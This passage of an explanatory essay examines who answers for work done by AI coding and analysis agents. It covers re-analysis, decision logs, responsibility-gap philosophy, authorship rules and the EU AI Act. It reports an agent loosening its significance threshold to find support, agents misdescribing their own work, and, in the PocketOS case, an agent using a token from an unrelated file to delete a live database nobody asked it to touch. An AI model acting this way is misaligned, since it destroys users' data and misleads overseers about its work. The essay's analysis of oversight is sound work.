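The retailer could also ask a second analyst to answer the same question from the original data. If that analyst starts from the business problem and doesn't see the first report, this can expose an unsuitable method or a doubtful framing as well as a coding error. The second analyst should also use a different model or none, because repeating the work with the same model can't expose that model's biases.

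Software can help with a narrower part of this problem. An agent usually looks at the data before choosing which analysis to report, which makes an ordinary *p*-value misleading. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that an agent's choice of analysis, unlike a person's, can be replayed. It treats the agent as a random function that takes a prompt and a dataset and returns an analysis, with the model, tools and settings fixed.

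Suppose the retailer's agent reports a link between slow delivery and lost customers with a *p*-value of 0.01. The retailer could create 1,000 versions of the data without this link and give each one to the same agent with the same prompt. If the agent reports a *p*-value of 0.01 or lower for 200 of them, a result this strong would turn up 20 per cent of the time even with no real link. The manager couldn't have a human analyst repeat the work 1,000 times. But this test leaves out choices the manager made after seeing early results, and an agent that consistently uses an unsuitable method will use it in every run.

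Adding an AI reviewer is cheaper, but people may defer to the reviewer as well. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study by Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged an AI's answers and actions, some of them with an AI assistant. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5 per cent without an assistant, 61.7 per cent with one assistant and 64.5 per cent with another. But when the AI was wrong, people caught 36.7 per cent of the mistakes alone and only 20.6 per cent with an assistant. This decline barely affected overall accuracy because the assistants improved people's judgments when the AI was right.

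### Decision logs and measuring deferral

A decision log lists each choice, whether the person or the agent proposed it, the alternatives, and the reasons. The log would be more reliable if software built it from the session as the work happened, since most participants in the Anthropic trial left the agent out of their own accounts. A reader could then see that the agent had suggested weighting by production and that nobody had discussed the alternative.

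Reading an agent's logs can reveal problems that aren't visible in its results. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) examined the plans and conclusions that agents wrote in the study of immigration and social policy. In one run where Claude Code was told to look for support, it loosened its significance threshold to accept a *p*-value of 0.10.

Someone still has to read the log, and an agent can list only the choices it recognises as choices. It may also describe its work inaccurately, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend comparing its summary with the raw record of its actions. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, reports that researchers wanted to know which sources an agent had left out and whether it had followed the method they asked for.

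Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. That tests whether reviewers notice mistakes, but not whether they defer to the agent when both options are sound. A company could measure deferral the way the trial did, by having the agent recommend one of two acceptable options at random and counting how often its analysts agree. The company would need the analysts' consent and would have to limit the test to choices where either option would serve the client.

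## Who answers for the result

Suppose the retailer accepts the agent's report, spends £200,000 on faster delivery, and finds that repeat purchases don't recover. A decision log might show that the agent proposed dropping guest checkouts and that the manager agreed. But the log wouldn't settle who should answer for the wasted money, partly because "responsible" can mean several different things.

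### Doing, deciding, explaining and being liable

One sense of responsibility is doing the work, such as writing the queries and fitting the model. Another is making the decisions, such as not counting guest checkouts. A third is being able to give the reasons for the result and answer questions about them. The last is liability, which means that if the result is wrong, the responsible person or company may have to pay for the loss, correct the record or face punishment.

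An analyst who wrote the report by hand would probably be responsible in the first three senses and share the liability with the employer. When an agent writes it, these responsibilities can fall to different parties. The agent can do nearly all the work and make many of the decisions, as Claude Code did in Anthropic's usage study, but the board will still expect the manager to explain the report, and the company will still bear the loss.

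An agent can also write an explanation, but it faces no consequences if the explanation is false. The manager may be able to repeat the agent's explanation but not defend it. Most analysts in Anthropic's judgment-calls trial repeated the agent's arguments as their own, which would satisfy a board that asked no follow-up questions.

In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) distinguish causing an outcome from being morally responsible for it. They argue that a person is morally responsible only if the person helped cause the outcome, is capable of moral choice, and had a relevant duty. A three-year-old who broke a plate in a gift shop caused the damage but can't make moral choices. The parent can make them, had a duty to supervise the child, and contributed to the damage by not doing so. Resnik and colleagues compare research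 agents to the child because they think current agents neither understand moral duties nor have any inner motivation to follow them. They accept that some philosophers require less for moral choice.

Liability is partly a separate matter, because the law can assign it to things that have no conscience, such as companies, which can own property and pay damages. Resnik and colleagues consider that courts may one day give AI systems a similar status, and warn that businesses selling or using agents would then have a motive to shift their own liability onto the agents. If liability shifted to an agent with no assets, the retailer would have nobody to recover its £200,000 from.

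### Blame with no owner, and blame on the wrong person

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone. The person must have had some control over what happened, and must have known, or been able to know, what was likely to follow. A driver whose brakes fail without warning meets neither condition, but one who skipped the brake inspection meets both, because they could have known about the danger and avoided it.

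In "The responsibility gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with learning machines, there may be nobody who meets both conditions. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, so we can blame the maker for a faulty design or the operator for misusing it. But a machine that learns may behave in ways neither could predict. In the retailer's case, the agent's developers couldn't have known that it would drop this shop's guest checkouts, and a manager who never heard about the choice couldn't have stopped it. It seems unfair to blame the developers or the manager, and blaming the agent achieves nothing.

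The main reply is that people can foresee and control a risk without predicting the particular accident. A dog's owner can't know which visitor it will bite, but can know that it bites and keep it on a lead. Likewise, a manager who knows that agents make unannounced choices can ask for a list of them before spending any money. This closes much of the gap, but not all of it, because the manager might read the list carefully and still miss a choice that the agent had left out.

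Resnik and colleagues would still hold the human user responsible. They acknowledge that universities don't usually hold senior scientists fully responsible for misconduct by their staff, but in those cases the staff member can answer for it. If an agent invents data and the user isn't held responsible, they argue, nobody is, which they consider indefensible. They also argue that publishing an agent's research without reviewing it is reckless, and American federal rules allow a finding of misconduct for reckless behaviour.

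The argument about recklessness is the stronger of the two because it rests on something the scientist did wrong. The need for someone to answer for the result doesn't show that a careful scientist deserves blame. It is a better reason to make the scientist correct the paper, or to make an employer pay, since the law often makes employers pay for mistakes that weren't their own fault.

Madeleine Clare Elish described the opposite danger in "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although the autopilot's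 disconnection had left them in a confusing emergency with almost no warning.

A manager who has to sign off hundreds of an agent's steps in ten minutes could end up in the same position, blamed for a mistake they had no real chance to find. A natural objection to Elish is that the nearest human is sometimes careless, and calling everyone in that position a crumple zone would excuse them. A fair judgment therefore depends on what the manager could have seen and changed in the time available. The manager had a fair chance to object if the final report stated that guest checkouts were missing, but if only line 212 of a query revealed it, the company should look first at how it set up the review.

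### What 17 scientists would hand over

Many of the 17 American scientists in Ai2's interviews, published in November 2026, were glad to hand over slow, repetitive work to AI, such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and dealing with administration. They hoped to spend the time saved on fieldwork, mentoring and new ideas.

They insisted on checking the agents' results. Several compared an agent's answers with the original publications because they worried about small errors in confident statements and about tools that find only the studies supporting a favoured idea. They also wanted to know which files and data an agent had opened. A correct analysis may still be unusable if the agent read confidential records about study participants.

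The scientists disagreed more about which work to keep for themselves. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist refused to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results. An early-career biologist limited AI use while learning skills to pass on to future students. Another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the scientist had learned nothing from producing it. A scientist who never learned the method will also find it harder to explain the result or notice that it is wrong. So a trainee might benefit from doing by hand a procedure that an experienced scientist could safely automate.

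The study had only 17 participants, drawn from a network Ai2 had built through earlier surveys, so it can show what kinds of concern exist but not how common they are. Ai2 calls it exploratory. Participants were also partly predicting how they would treat more autonomous agents in the future.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. When exploring possible directions, these scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate, so the biologist who refused to do this may be unusual. Once they were developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of the requests they made while carrying out research, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. They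 may have checked the other answers in ways the messages can't show, such as opening the original paper or rerunning the code. The sample also leaves out scientists who avoid ChatGPT.

### Rules for authors

Scientific publishing already separates doing the work from answering for it. *Navigating the new frontier*, a review of AI in stroke care, notes that the Committee on Publication Ethics and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose guidance many journals follow, both rule out AI authors. They do so because an author has to take responsibility for the work, and an AI system can't.

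*AI and authorship*, a set of norms published in September 2026, makes human authors solely accountable for everything they submit, including anything AI analysed or coded. They must check the data, code, statistical claims and conclusions, and disclose which tool and version they used, when, and for which tasks. A scientist who let an agent choose the statistical method would therefore be as accountable for that choice as one who chose it without AI.

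When an agent does nearly everything, these rules can leave a paper with no eligible author, because the humans may have contributed too little to qualify and the agent can't be an author. Resnik and colleagues would solve this by requiring people to take a larger part from the start. Failing that, they suggest that a person could audit the data, repeat an experiment or propose another interpretation, though they admit that adding human work at the end is a poor substitute. It could also become a formality, in which someone does just enough to qualify as an author.

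STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has added a test of whether authors can explain their work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the change to AI, which has made it much easier to produce a paper on an important problem without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone studies it. The *Call for Papers* for STOC 2027 requires all authors to be human and makes them fully responsible for the contents. They may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

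Every submission also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author, visible on screen, explains the results, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides and editing but not to give the talk. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

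The rule lets an agent find the proof, as long as a person understands it. This is easier to enforce than a limit on AI use, since nobody can reliably tell who or what wrote a proof. But a recording is a weak test of understanding, because an author could rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt with a question. A good mathematician could also give a poor talk. STOC describes all its new policies as experiments. A short live discussion would be a stronger test if reviewers had time for it.

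A company could use the same approach. Before spending £200,000, the retailer's board could ask the manager to explain, without the agent's help, who counts as a repeat customer and what would have changed the conclusion.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

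Most data analysis falls outside this duty. The Act lists high-risk uses by purpose, including hiring, education, policing and judging creditworthiness. A study of why repeat purchases fell isn't on the list. A European company that set out to sort loan applicants, as CarCorp did in America, could well be covered. The duty would then apply mainly to the finished scoring system, not to the coding agent that helped build it, so the agent's choice of target could go unchecked until the system was ready.

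The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Article 14 is a better answer to the problem Elish described than simply requiring human approval, because it obliges the maker to give the overseer usable controls. But it can't guarantee that the overseer will use them. The analysts in the judgment-calls trial were free to reject the agent's advice and rarely did.

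### The PocketOS deletion

People might never discover that the retailer's report was wrong, but they notice when an agent deletes a database, and those involved have to explain their part. PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Accounts of the incident use the name Cursor for both the tool and the company.

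PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. By his account, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

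To do this, it needed access to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent searched the files it could read and, in one unrelated to the task, found a token, a kind of password for software. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single command, which deleted the live database in nine seconds. Farrant (2026) reports in *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings.

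Abdelwahab gave Railway's account that week in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It matches Crane's on the command but differs on the permissions and backups.

| | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Every token had full powers, and nothing warned him | Narrower tokens existed, but the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious |
| Deletion | The command needed no confirmation | The command took effect at once, although the same action on Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo it |
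| Backups | Railway kept them in the same volume, so they disappeared too | Railway also had separate copies off-site, but the deletion made backups look unavailable |
| Data | PocketOS restored a copy three months old and rebuilt some later records by hand | Railway recovered all of it |

Crane wrote before Railway recovered the data, which explains part of the disagreement. But The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that a three-month gap remained after the recovery, so the accounts still conflict on how much data PocketOS permanently lost.

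Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He pointed out that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and that he had paid for a leading model and given it explicit safety rules. He put off the question of Anthropic's responsibility. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly when The Deep Dive published its report. Abdelwahab said the agent's misreading of its task was the immediate cause but accepted that Railway's design had made the deletion too easy. Tom's Hardware took the post as an admission of some fault. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the command the agent used.

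Many reports focused on the agent's own explanation. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, because the model wrote it afterwards, in reply to a question that invited a confession. The rule it said it had broken was also about destructive commands in git, the system that tracks changes to code. Deleting a database volume goes against the purpose of that rule but doesn't violate its wording. Crane sensibly concluded from this that written instructions to a model are only advice and that the limits have to be set in the permissions.

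### Three ways to assign responsibility

If responsibility belongs to whoever gave the instruction, PocketOS is responsible for everything. This rule is simple, and it suits the customers' position, since they had a contract with PocketOS and no dealings with Cursor or Railway. Ji and colleagues, whose UnderspecBench tests this kind of mistake, attribute the loss partly to an instruction that didn't confine the agent to staging. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames a decision to give the agent access to the live system. But Crane says he didn't know the token gave that access, and he had asked for nothing destructive. Blaming him alone would hold him responsible for the failures of a system that other companies designed.

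Responsibility spreads more widely if it falls on everyone who could have prevented the harm. PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it, required approval before the agent ran commands, and kept a more recent copy of its data elsewhere. Cursor could have blocked the command, and Anthropic could have trained the model to ask before deleting anything it wasn't told to delete. Railway could have added the delay earlier. This was probably among the easiest precautions to take, since Railway already offered a delay on its website and extended it to the command within days. The companies needed to foresee only that a person or program would eventually delete the wrong thing, not what the agent would do that Friday. The responsibility gap in this case is therefore small, even though nobody chose the outcome.

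The weakness of this approach is that each party can point to a precaution another failed to take, as Crane and Railway did. Hindsight also makes every missing precaution look obvious.

Assigning responsibility by profit would put more of the cost on Cursor, Anthropic and Railway, which all earn money when customers let agents work on live systems. They can spread occasional losses across many customers more easily than a small business can absorb one, and paying for accidents would give them a reason to make their products safer. But PocketOS also profited, from cheaper programming, and a company can profit without being at fault. If a customer lost data because it had published its own password, charging a company that had been careful would compensate the customer without preventing the next loss.

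Blame seems best assigned by asking who could have prevented the harm, because that depends most closely on what each party controlled and knew. Who gave the instruction is a better guide to who owes customers an explanation, and who profited is most useful for deciding who should pay when nobody was careless. In practice, contracts and courts may divide the cost differently. Crane said he had contacted lawyers.

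The same reasoning gives a less comfortable answer for the retailer's report. The manager could have asked which customers the agent left out, and the agent's maker could have built software that lists such choices automatically. But because no system failed and no records were deleted, the retailer may blame the £200,000 on fickle customers and never look for anyone to hold responsible.
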